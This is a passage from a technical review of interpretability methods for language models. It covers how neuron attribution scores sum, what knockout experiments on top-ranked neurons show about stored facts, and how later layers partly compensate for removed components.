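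The log-probability increases at each layer add up exactly to the total increase. Suppose the answer's log probability, calculated from the residual stream, starts at −10 and is −8, −5 and −2 after three successive steps. The steps score 2, 3 and 3, which sum to 8, the difference between the first and last values. The intermediate values cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. For number facts in Llama-7B, Yu and Ananiadou report a total of 2.22 for the attention layers and 5.60 for the feed-forward layers. The answer's log probability therefore rose by 7.82 through the model, a roughly 2,500-fold increase in probability.

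Neurons in the same layer don't follow one another in this way. Each neuron's score is calculated from the state before the layer's output is added, without the layer's other neurons. That is why the two copies of one neuron in the four-token example had separate scores summing to 3.63 but a joint score of 3.00. Adding the copies in sequence would give the first a score of 1.81 and the second 1.19. These would sum to the joint score, but each copy's score would depend on the arbitrary choice of which to add first.

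The error can also go the other way. A neuron that adds 6, 2, 2 and 2 to the four logits scores 3.00, and one that subtracts the same amounts scores −3.97. Together they leave the logits unchanged, but their separate scores sum to −0.97.

When contributions are small, the sum of the neurons' separate scores exceeds their joint score by the sum of the covariances between all pairs of neurons in the layer. Each covariance is between what the two neurons add to the logits across the vocabulary, with every token weighted by its current probability. Neurons that raise the logits of the same tokens make the sum of scores too high, and neurons with opposite effects make it too low. Each feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has about 60 million pairs, so even tiny covariances can matter.

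Yu and Ananiadou's own figures show how close the scores come to adding up. They scored each feed-forward layer of Llama-7B as a single vector and also added up the scores of its neurons. Summed over all layers, the results were:

| Answer | Layers scored whole | Neurons scored separately | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | 1.74 | 2.5 | +44% |
| capital | 4.30 | 5.1 | +19% |
| country | 2.90 | 3.6 | +24% |
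| colour | 4.02 | 4.9 | +22% |
| number | 5.60 | 6.5 | +16% |
| month | 3.05 | 2.8 | −8% |

The two columns differ by less than 1 in every row, which is small compared with the positive totals of around 70 to 90 but large compared with the net totals. Dividing by the layer sum, which is what the feed-forward layers actually contributed by this measure, raises the top 100 neurons' share for language facts from 256% to 368%. The sum of these neurons' scores, 6.4, may itself be too high, since many of them presumably favour the same answer and their joint effect would then be smaller. A researcher could check this by adding the outputs of each layer's top neurons into a single vector and scoring it.

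### Scores designed to add up

Some attribution methods guarantee that the scores add up to the output being explained. This property is called conservation or, often, completeness. Integrated gradients have it when applied to a model's inputs. The method moves the inputs from a baseline to their actual values in tiny steps. At each step, the change in the output is the sum, over all inputs, of the output's slope with respect to that input times the input's change. Each input is credited with its own terms, so the scores add up to the whole change in the output. In practice, researchers take a limited number of steps, so the scores add up only approximately.

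The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to neurons inside the model. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers have adapted integrated gradients to internal neurons in several ways that need not satisfy the original conditions. Arora and colleagues used a version that varies a neuron's activation as if it were an input. When neurons can replace each other, like the pair feeding min(y₁ + y₂, 1), their scores can then sum to zero even though together they produce an output of 1.

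RelP keeps the total the same from layer to layer as long as it halves the slopes at the gates. Without the halving, a path's score would double at each gated layer, and after ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large.

Even with a conserving method, scores from all layers generally don't add up to the output. When an early neuron acts through a later one, both receive credit for the same effect. In the four-neuron network from the background section, activation times gradient gives 4 to Trigger, 3 to Main and 1 to Minor. These scores add up to 8, but the neurons raise the logit of "Paris" by only 4. Direct effects avoid this double counting because they credit only the last neuron on each path. Shapley values avoid it by dividing the credit between the neurons.

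Arora and colleagues compare each neuron's score with the output instead of with a sum of scores. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the summed top five logits. Because each score is at least 0.5%, together they must add up to at least 128% of the output. The total can exceed 100% when neurons along a path are credited for the same effect, or when there are negative scores elsewhere in the model. The threshold is a sensible way to choose neurons for closer study, but their summed score isn't the fraction of the output that they explain.

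### What to report

A study should give all three totals next to the top neurons' sum. A reader can calculate the third total from any two, but if the study gives only one, the same neurons can look like the whole mechanism or a small part of it, depending on which total it is. The study should leave the share of the net total blank where that total is near zero or negative. An average can hide this problem. If the net total were 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, it would average zero even though it isn't zero on any prompt. The median of the shares for each prompt, reported with the number of prompts that have no meaningful share, would be more informative than a ratio of two averages.

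The cumulative curve plots the running sum of scores against the number of neurons in ranked order, and it contains more information than any single cut-off. It shows how quickly the sum reaches the net total, how far it overshoots and how much the negative scores then subtract. It also shows whether a cut-off of 100 neurons falls at a natural break or in the middle of a steady climb. Yu and Ananiadou give only the values at 100 neurons, 200 neurons, the peak and the end, and not the number of neurons at the peak.

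A report should also give the number of top neurons as a fraction of all neurons. Reaching 90% of the net total takes about four times as many components in Mistral as in GPT-2, but their share of the model is a third as large. For attention neurons counted separately at each position, the fraction also depends on the length of the prompt. The top 200 in Llama-7B are 0.015% of the pool for a ten-token prompt and half that for a twenty-token prompt.

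Finally, the study should state what the scores add up to. For direct logit contributions, it can quickly check the sum against the model's actual logit, after allowing for the token's original vector. For log-probability increases, it should report the sum over neurons next to the sum over layers, so that readers can see how much of the total is an artefact of scoring neurons separately.

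## Knocking out the top neurons

If a ranking of neurons is right, the model should need the neurons at the top more than the others. Researchers test this by disabling the top neurons and running the model again. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the intact model on a prompt, score every neuron and rank them.
2. Disable the *k* highest-ranked neurons, run the same prompt again, and record how far the answer's probability, log probability or margin falls.
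3. Repeat with larger values of *k* and plot the loss against *k*.
4. Do the same with control sets of equal size, usually neurons drawn at random.

The gap between the two curves shows how much more damage it does to knock out the top-ranked neurons than an arbitrary set of the same size. Plotting the loss as a percentage of the original probability hides much of the damage once the loss is large. Losses of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same, but the second leaves a tenth as much probability, which lowers the log probability by a further 2.3.

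Oskin plotted how often removing components changed the first choice of token in the small model from the previous section's component counts. Removing random components changed at most 5% of predictions at any *k*. Removing the top 128 components, or 0.3% of the total, changed nearly all predictions.

For each prediction, Oskin removed components from the top of the ranking, one more each time, until the model chose a different token. The median number removed was 13. This excludes predictions whose token never changed, however many top components were removed, so 13 is too low if anything.

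This search doesn't always find the smallest set. In the four-neuron network from the background section, Main and Minor rank first and second by direct effect, and "Paris" stays ahead after both are removed. Removing either Spare or Trigger as well puts "London" ahead, so the search would report three neurons, although removing Trigger alone is enough.

Changing the model's first choice is also easier than making its original answer very unlikely. If "Paris" has a probability of 60% and "London" 20%, their log probabilities differ by 1.1, and closing that gap makes them equally likely. To lower the probability of "Paris" by 99%, its log probability must fall by 4.6. Oskin's count of 13 components and Yu and Ananiadou's count of 300 disabled neurons therefore measure different effects.

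The two studies also differ in where they disable a neuron. Oskin disables it only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Yu and Ananiadou describe setting a neuron's parameters to zero, which disables it at every position, including "France". This can change what later attention heads bring to the last position, an effect that the neuron's direct score doesn't include.

### What to put in a neuron's place

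Disabling a neuron means replacing its activation with another value, and the effect depends on which value is used. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a prompt about France, 2 on a prompt about Germany, and 5 on average over many texts. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Paris". On the France prompt, replacing the activation with zero lowers the logit by 3, replacing it with the average lowers it by 0.5, and replacing it with the value from the Germany prompt lowers it by 2.

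Setting a neuron's activation to zero removes everything the neuron adds. Replacing it with the neuron's average activation removes only what is unusual about this prompt and leaves the constant part, which later layers may rely on regardless of the text's topic. Replacing it with the activation from another prompt measures the effect of the difference between the two prompts. If the original prompt is about a country, a neuron that responds equally to every country has no effect when the other prompt is about Germany, but may have a large one when it is about cooking.

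Replacing a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another prompt can itself cause damage. A neuron that is active on nearly all text may never have an activation of zero. The average can be just as unrealistic. A neuron that is at 0 on half of all texts and at 10 on the other half has an average of 5, a value it never takes. A value from the Germany prompt is realistic but may promote "Berlin", which makes "Paris" less likely, on top of the effect of losing information about France. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead uses the constant that minimises the model's average loss. No other constant would make the component look less important by this measure, but finding the best one requires a separate optimisation for each component.

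The choice of replacement value often matters little for the top neurons. When Oskin replaced the same components with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points. A component usually ranks high because it contributes an unusually large amount on the given prompt, and all three replacements remove most of that contribution.

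It can matter a great deal for units that the model relies on for all text. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, found seven such units in Llama-3.3-70B and three in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They multiplied the units' activations by various factors and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

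| Activations multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Reversing the sign of an activation changes it twice as much as zeroing it but does far less damage. The rest of the model seems to depend more on these units being far from zero than on their exact values. If the units have similar activations on most text, replacing each activation with its average would do little harm, so a researcher who used this method could miss units that break the model when zeroed.

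### The 300-neuron experiment

For each factual prompt, Yu and Ananiadou disabled the 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons with the highest log-probability increases. They report how much the answer's probability and reciprocal rank fell on average, but the main text and the appendix text give different figures.

| | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability lost, main text | 99.2% | 99.6% |
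| Probability lost, appendix text | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Reciprocal rank lost, main text | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Reciprocal rank lost, appendix text | 91.1% | 88.4% |

Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered the probability by 0.14% and the reciprocal rank by 0.22%.

A table in the appendix that lists the losses by type of answer supports the main text. In both models, every type lost at least 96% of its reciprocal rank, so the averages cannot be 91.1% and 88.4%. For Llama-7B, the table gives a probability loss of 99% for every type, which fits an average of 99.6% if the entries are rounded down. The lower figures may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

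The discrepancy is larger than it looks, because in Llama-7B the answer keeps 0.4% of its probability according to the main text and 2.9%, about seven times as much, according to the appendix text. Its average reciprocal rank falls from 0.551 to 0.017 (equivalent to about 59th place) according to the main text, and to 0.064 (about 16th place) according to the appendix text. By either account, the model no longer gives the answer on most prompts.

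The 300 neurons make up 0.13% of the neurons in GPT2-large and 0.06% in Llama-7B, counting each attention channel once. The losses reported in the main text would lower the answer's average probability from 7.1% to about 0.06% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to about 0.09% in Llama-7B. In GPT2-large, that is still nearly 30 times the probability it would get from a uniform guess over the vocabulary, so the model would still favour the answer to some extent.

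### How much of the result follows from the ranking

Yu and Ananiadou chose these neurons because they raise the answer's log probability, so removing them should lower it. For language facts in Llama-7B, the top 300 scores add up to 11.4, which predicts a collapse. A fall of 4.6 in log probability is enough to cut the answer's probability by 99%.

A collapse is therefore possible even if the top neurons provide only a small part of the support for the answer. The positive scores of all attention and feed-forward neurons add up to 107.9 for the same facts, and 4.6 is about 4% of that. Support and opposition nearly cancel in the intact model, so removing a modest amount of support is enough to cause a collapse. The scores of neurons in the same layer don't add up exactly, but the error would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

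The small effect of knocking out random neurons is also nearly guaranteed. A random draw of 200 attention channels and 100 feed-forward neurons from Llama-7B would include, on average, about a third of one neuron from the top 300. Most scores in such a draw are close to zero, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel. For language facts, the scores predict that knocking out these neurons would reduce the answer's probability by about 1%. The contrast between 99.6% and 0.14% confirms that the scores have the right sign and roughly the right order, but not that the answer depends on a small, separate mechanism.

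The ranking doesn't show how the remaining neurons respond when the top ones are removed. If they had made up for the loss, as Spare does for Main in the four-neuron network, the probability would have stayed high despite the large scores of the missing neurons. The experiment shows that the rest of the model could not replace all 300 at once, although it may have replaced some of them.

A more demanding comparison would be to disable enough neurons ranked below the top 300 for their scores to add up to 11.4 as well. If those neurons averaged 0.01 each, it would take 1,140 of them. If the answer collapsed just as completely, the top 300 would differ only in concentrating the same support in fewer neurons.

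### Smaller sets in BERT and GPT-2

Dai and colleagues removed far fewer neurons, zeroing only the roughly four they had found for each fact in BERT. This lowered the correct answer's probability by 29% on average, which corresponds to a fall of 0.34 in log probability. Zeroing about four neurons chosen by activation size lowered it by only 1.5%, and raised it for one type of fact, who developed a product.

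They also doubled the activations of the selected neurons, which raised the answer's probability by 31%. Doubling neurons chosen by activation size lowered it by 1.3%. The 31% rise makes it less likely that zeroing the selected neurons lowered the probability simply by disrupting BERT, since general disruption would be unlikely to raise it. But the answer kept 71% of its probability when its "knowledge neurons" were zeroed, so they hold at most part of what BERT uses to produce it.

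In GPT-2 Small, a similar test gave the opposite result. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) used integrated gradients to find the top 20 neurons in the last feed-forward layer for each of 20 factual prompts. Zeroing them raised the correct answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 prompts (by up to 24.3 points), barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one.

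Many of these neurons recurred across prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified from their behaviour on ordinary text. Eight of the 27 appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. Many push the prediction toward common words such as "the" and "in". Balogh concludes that attention has already brought the fact into the residual stream by this point, and that the neurons adjust the prediction instead of storing the fact.

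The scoring may also explain part of the rise. Exact integrated gradients match the effect of zeroing each neuron alone, so removing neurons with high positive scores should not raise the answer's probability unless they interact strongly. But if the ranking ignored signs, it would also include neurons that lower that probability, and removing those would raise it.

The experiment does not refute the results in BERT either. Dai and colleagues searched all twelve layers, kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings of a fact, and found that facts of different types shared almost no neurons. Balogh's conclusion applies to one layer of one small model, in which a factual answer competes with common function words until the end. The experiment does show that neurons with high importance scores can make an answer less likely.

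### Neurons chosen without looking at the answer

A large loss from knocking out neurons is more informative if they weren't selected using the answer's probability. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to a type of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. For each of twelve relations, they scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2 by how well its output, averaged over a prompt, distinguishes prompts about that relation from prompts about the others. This score does not reward a neuron for promoting the correct answer.

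Liu and colleagues' units differ somewhat from neurons in the usual sense. They count separately the two numbers that the model multiplies to get a neuron's activation, and they also include the coordinates of each layer's output. The 7-billion-parameter model has 835,584 of these units. They zeroed the top 3,000 for a relation, or 0.36%, and tested the model on 50 facts about people, companies or places that did not appear in the facts used to find the units.

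Accuracy fell for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random units made little difference. But accuracy fell to zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, disabling just 50 units lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after disabling 50,000 units.

The model gets more facts wrong as more of the top units are disabled, and Liu and colleagues tested whether the later failures come from the units added last. They took 103 questions that the model answered correctly without the top 1,000 units but not without the top 3,000. When they disabled only the units ranked 1,001 to 3,000, the model got 25 of these questions wrong. It got the other 78 wrong only when both groups of units were disabled.

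The increase in damage between two points on a knockout curve therefore doesn't measure the importance of the neurons added between them. Knocking out the first 1,000 neurons can reduce the margin on a fact while the model still answers correctly. Knocking out more can then change the answer, even if removing only those later neurons would have been harmless. This is hard to see from accuracy, which stays the same until the margin reaches zero.

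The facts the model still got right after the knockout tended to be more common in a large collection of web text and other documents, which Liu and colleagues used as a stand-in for Llama-2's training data. This was true of nine of the twelve relations in the smaller model (p = 0.11) and nine of eleven in the larger one (p = 0.03). One possible reason is that the model predicts common facts with a larger margin, so the margin has to shrink more before the model gets them wrong.

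### Controls stronger than random neurons

Random neurons are a weak control here, as they were for the query neurons. A closer match for each top neuron is another neuron in the same layer that writes a vector of similar length on the same prompt. Length matters because removing any large vector disturbs the residual stream, whatever it represents.

Yu and Ananiadou compared their 300 neurons only with random ones. Their test of eight static scores comes closer to a matched control, since one of the scores was activation size times the length of the output vector. Zeroing the top ten feed-forward neurons by that score made the answer slightly more likely in both models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why zeroing the top ten by log-probability increase does so much damage. But the neurons in the comparison weren't matched by layer, and the set of 300 hasn't been tested this way.

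Matching makes the control neurons more like the top neurons, but it can't show whether the top neurons are specific to the fact. Testing that requires disabling the same top neurons and checking the model on something other than the fact.

#### Unrelated facts

Yu and Ananiadou ran this test on attention heads. For each type of answer, they disabled the top 1% of heads, which is seven heads in GPT2-large and ten in Llama-7B. The probability of answers of that type fell by 53% in GPT2-large and 48% in Llama-7B, while the probability of unrelated types fell by only about 9% in each model.

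Disabling heads affected related types much more. In Llama-7B, disabling the heads for countries or the heads for capitals cut the other type's probability by just over half, about as much as it cut the probability of the heads' own type. The heads seem to be used for geographical facts in general. If the heads for capitals had been tested only on capitals, they could have looked specific to capitals, and without the test on months and numbers, one couldn't have told whether they were specific to anything.

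The 300 neurons need the same test. Most of the neurons in a prompt's set don't appear in the sets for other facts of the same type, but disabling the few that do could still cause much of the loss. Disabling the set for France on prompts about Germany, and on prompts about numbers, would show how much of the loss is specific to one fact, how much is common to facts about countries, and how much is common to factual answers in general.

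Dai and colleagues tested whole relations by zeroing the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often in their results for a relation. They then measured BERT's perplexity on the missing words in prompts about that relation and about others.

| Relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
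| occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage is concentrated in the chosen relation. But BERT's initial perplexity of 1,450 on birthplaces means that it typically gave the right one a probability of about 0.07%, so there was little knowledge to erase. Citizenship, the relation BERT predicted best, was also the hardest to damage.

Liu and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Disabling 3,000 units for one relation had little effect on the average accuracy for the others, but some pairs of relations affected each other strongly. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 units, and disabling the father units reduced accuracy on questions about mothers. Disabling constellation units reduced accuracy on questions about which continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both relations involve location.

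Other knockouts improved performance. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose when Liu and colleagues disabled the units for five of the other eleven relations. With 50 test facts, each fact counts for two percentage points, so small rises could be due to chance. Disabling larger sets of units also affected relations other than the one targeted. When the team disabled 50,000 units for the location of company headquarters, accuracy on every relation fell close to zero.

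#### The rest of the vocabulary and ordinary text

Oskin checks for wider damage on the same prompt using the specificity ratio from the comparison of static scores. This ratio is the fall in the answer's logit divided by the average size of the change in the other logits. A ratio near 1 means the answer's logit fell by about as much as a typical token's logit changed. The table lists the ratios for smaller sets alongside those for 64 components.

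| Ranking | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

When components are ranked by direct contribution, the damage becomes more specific as the set grows, at least up to 64 components. This is evidence against the idea that removing more components simply breaks the model. But the ratio is a poor test of whether the damage extends to tokens similar to the answer. If a knockout lowered the logits of "Paris", "London" and every other capital by 5, the ratio would still be high, because capitals are a tiny part of the vocabulary. The margin would show this if the strongest competitor were another capital.

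Testing on ordinary text shows whether removing the neurons affects other predictions too. If a set of neurons affects only the recall of facts about capitals, removing it should hardly change the model's perplexity on general articles. When Balogh zeroed 20 of the 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small that recurred in the factual test, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 2.1%. These neurons appear to help with ordinary text while making some factual answers less likely.

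### Large losses that are not specific

The units that Qin and colleagues found show that the damage from knocking out neurons can be far from specific. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the researchers zeroed three units in turn and asked the model for the capital of France. "Paris" was still the most probable token after the first and second, with probabilities of 74% and 46%. After the third, its probability was 0.0005% and it ranked 30,698th. In percentage terms, zeroing the three units damaged this answer more than knocking out 300 neurons damaged the average answer in Llama-7B.

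But Qin and colleagues ranked units without looking for anything to do with France. They added random noise to the vectors of a short Wikipedia passage 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed units from the top of the ranking until perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. In this model, 16 varied inputs, including texts in other languages, all led to the same three units.

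Without these units, the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Its answers were strings of meaningless characters. Qwen2.5-72B also collapsed after losing three units, and Llama-3.3-70B after losing seven. Across 21 models, the sets ranged from 3 to 45 units.

The usual controls would not have revealed the problem. In the three largest models, disabling up to 1,000 units at random, or the top 1,000 by activation size or gradient, raised perplexity far less than disabling the critical few. A researcher who tested only the question about France would have concluded that the three units store the name of its capital, citing the nearly total loss on that question and the three sets of controls. Only the tests on other tasks and ordinary text show that disabling these units does broader damage.

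The critical units are mainly in the outputs of feed-forward layers, where each coordinate combines contributions from every neuron in the layer, so most of them are apparently not neurons in the sense used for the 300. When Qin and colleagues disabled the top 1,000 units inside the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose from 18 to 307. Disabling four critical units raised it to 1.6 million. The finding therefore doesn't mean that removing any three ordinary neurons could have the same effect.

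The collapse is also abrupt. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing any three of the four critical units raised perplexity only to between 23 and 25. No single removal raised it above 18.5, so testing the units one at a time would have missed them. A sudden drop in a knockout curve can therefore occur because the last unit removed completed a set, even if that unit was no more important than the earlier ones.

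Knocking out a group of neurons can cause general damage even if each neuron is specific on its own. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, study "Rosetta neurons", which have counterparts in other, independently trained models. To find them, they run two models on the same text and correlate the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They match two neurons if each is the other's closest counterpart.

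Some of these neurons respond to a very narrow range of text. Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron from a 6.9-billion-parameter model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of programs in several languages, and it scored 0.98 out of 1. Yet disabling all the Rosetta neurons sharply degraded the model's performance.

This general damage differs from the collapse after three units because the population covers many subjects, so removing it takes away many specific functions at once. The population is also large, and a model with ten times as many neurons in total has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons. Removing them could well remove a factual answer too, but the loss wouldn't show which of the neurons the answer depended on, or whether any of those respond to the fact itself.

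## Why a knockout costs less than the scores predict

Direct contributions to a logit add up, so they can be used to predict how much any knockout should lower it. If four components contribute 3 units in total, removing them should lower the answer's logit by 3. Oskin compared these predictions with the actual falls in the same small model. The actual fall was only 42% of the predicted one for the top 4 components, 50% for the top 16 and 47% for the top 64.

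Oskin attributes the gap to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are removed. The final normalisation may account for part of the gap, because these figures use the raw logit, which tends to rise when a knockout shrinks the residual stream. In GPT-2 the same ratio was negative, meaning the answer's logit rose after Oskin removed components that supported it. Comparing predicted and actual changes in the margin would give a better estimate of how much the other components compensate.

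### A rough estimate for Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou don't compare the predicted and actual effects of knocking out their 300 neurons, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. For language facts, the neurons' scores sum to 11.4, which is the predicted fall in log probability. Knocking them out reduced the answer's probability by 99% on these facts, and by 99.6% on average over all six types of answer. These reductions correspond to falls of 4.6 and 5.5 in log probability, or 40% and 48% of the prediction, close to Oskin's result.

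The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because a fall in average probability is not the same as an average fall in log probability. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed only ten feed-forward neurons, the log of the average probability fell by 0.85, but the average log probability fell about twice as much, by 1.67 (from −2.24 to −3.91). Average probability depends mostly on the prompts where the model is confident, while a few prompts where the probability drops almost to zero can dominate average log probability. If the same factor of two applied to the 300 neurons, average log probability would fall by about 9 to 11, and the gap between the predicted and measured falls would almost disappear.

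Two other problems have opposite effects. Overlap between scores in the same layer probably makes 11.4 too high, while disabling the neurons at every position can do damage that isn't included in the scores. The published figures are therefore consistent with a large shortfall or almost none. Recording the log probability before and after the knockout on each prompt would remove the largest uncertainty.

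### Later layers make up part of the loss

Self-repair is a change in the remaining components after a knockout that restores part of what was lost. McGrath and colleagues call it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 1,209 factual prompts:

1. Run the intact model and record how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the top-ranked token.
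2. Replace the output of one attention layer at the last position with its output on a different prompt. Repeat this with 15 different prompts, because the results vary a lot.
3. Let the later layers respond, record their direct contributions again, and compare them with the originals.

In one example, knocking out attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several feed-forward layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less once attention was no longer raising it. McGrath and colleagues call this lowering effect "erasure".

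When a knockout reduces erasure by later components, it can look as if a backup has taken over the removed component's role, even though none has. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. The early component has a direct effect of 1, but removing it also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

After knockouts in the middle layers, stronger attention and weaker erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variation in the response, and nearly all of that response was weaker erasure. Stronger attention accounted for more of the response after knockouts in earlier layers.

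Direct scores can also understate the effect of a knockout. The earliest layers had almost no direct effect on the output, but knocking them out had large total effects because everything later depends on them. Direct scores therefore overstate the effect of a knockout mainly for components that are late enough to contribute directly to the output but early enough for other layers to compensate.

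McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause. An earlier study of GPT-2 Small had suggested that dropout causes self-repair, since switching parts off could lead the network to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would also favour backups, but they didn't test this.

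### Single heads and normalisation

Removing whole layers is a coarse test, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) knocked out individual attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They measured self-repair as the predicted fall in the correct token's logit minus the actual fall. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

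Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it more than made up for the knocked-out head, so the correct token's logit rose. This variation makes it risky to use Oskin's figure of about one half as a general correction factor.

Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later attention or feed-forward layer can respond. The cause is the final normalisation. If the knockout changes its divisor from *s* to *s′*, then for a head in the last layer

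change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes s/s′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just to the head's share.

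How often the stream shrinks depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. *s* fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across many heads and models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. The effect of rescaling would be much smaller if measured by the margin.

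Much of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer. Rushing and Nanda knocked out one head in layer 30 of Llama-7B. On over 40% of the tokens where it had contributed most, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such neurons had often been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the knockout. The compensating neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where the layer compensated most. A researcher therefore couldn't prevent self-repair by disabling a fixed list of neurons.

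Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation called the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in a running guess held in the residual stream. If an early head usually removes an error, a later head with the same ability removes it only when the early head is disabled. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. But induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, didn't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis probably doesn't cover everything a model does.

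### Switching on or responding in proportion

A single knockout can't show whether a component switches on only when another fails or compensates by degrees for any loss. In the four-neuron network from the background section, zeroing Main raises Spare's output from 0 to 3, which looks like a backup switching on. But Spare responds in proportion to the loss, so halving Main's output would raise Spare's to 1.5, and reducing Main's by a tenth would raise Spare's to 0.3.

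*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports this kind of graded test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, a "core" of one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers set these neurons to various strengths, or doses, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

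A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the partner statement. Suppose its activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, a dose of 0 sets the activation to 4 and a dose of −1 sets it to 2. An ordinary knockout sets the activation to zero, which is a dose of −2, so it reverses the signal and doubles it. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, so the knockout makes the neuron's signal for "false" twice as strong. The dose in an ordinary knockout therefore varies from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found.

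Ahmad and colleagues then looked at 81 later units, including neurons and directions inside attention heads, whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The contribution of a unit that switches on should stay the same until the dose passes a threshold, while that of a unit that responds in proportion should follow a straight line. The researchers fitted lines to the units' contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict each unit's contribution at +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of the unit's range.

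Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 worked against the core neurons and 16 worked with them. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, lowered the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1 in the intact model, but its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. Most of the apparent repair was therefore a reduction in opposition that already existed in the intact model.

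Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases the researchers checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated for attention heads. Much of the gap is probably due to the different methods. Swapping in the value from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, and rescaling has little effect on the verdict because the verdict is a difference between two sets of logits.

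The evidence covers only one task, measured at one position, and only units chosen for their link to words about truth. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so they are better evidence that the response is smooth than that it is exactly linear. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1. Zeroing 300 neurons at once could easily push a model into that range, where the straight lines no longer predict the effect.

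If most compensation is proportional, scores based on gradients should predict the effect of a knockout better than direct contributions do. For example, activation times gradient gives a score of 0.3 to the component that adds 1 and causes a subtraction of 0.7. This score still doesn't account for a dormant backup like Spare.

### Testing again after the first set is gone

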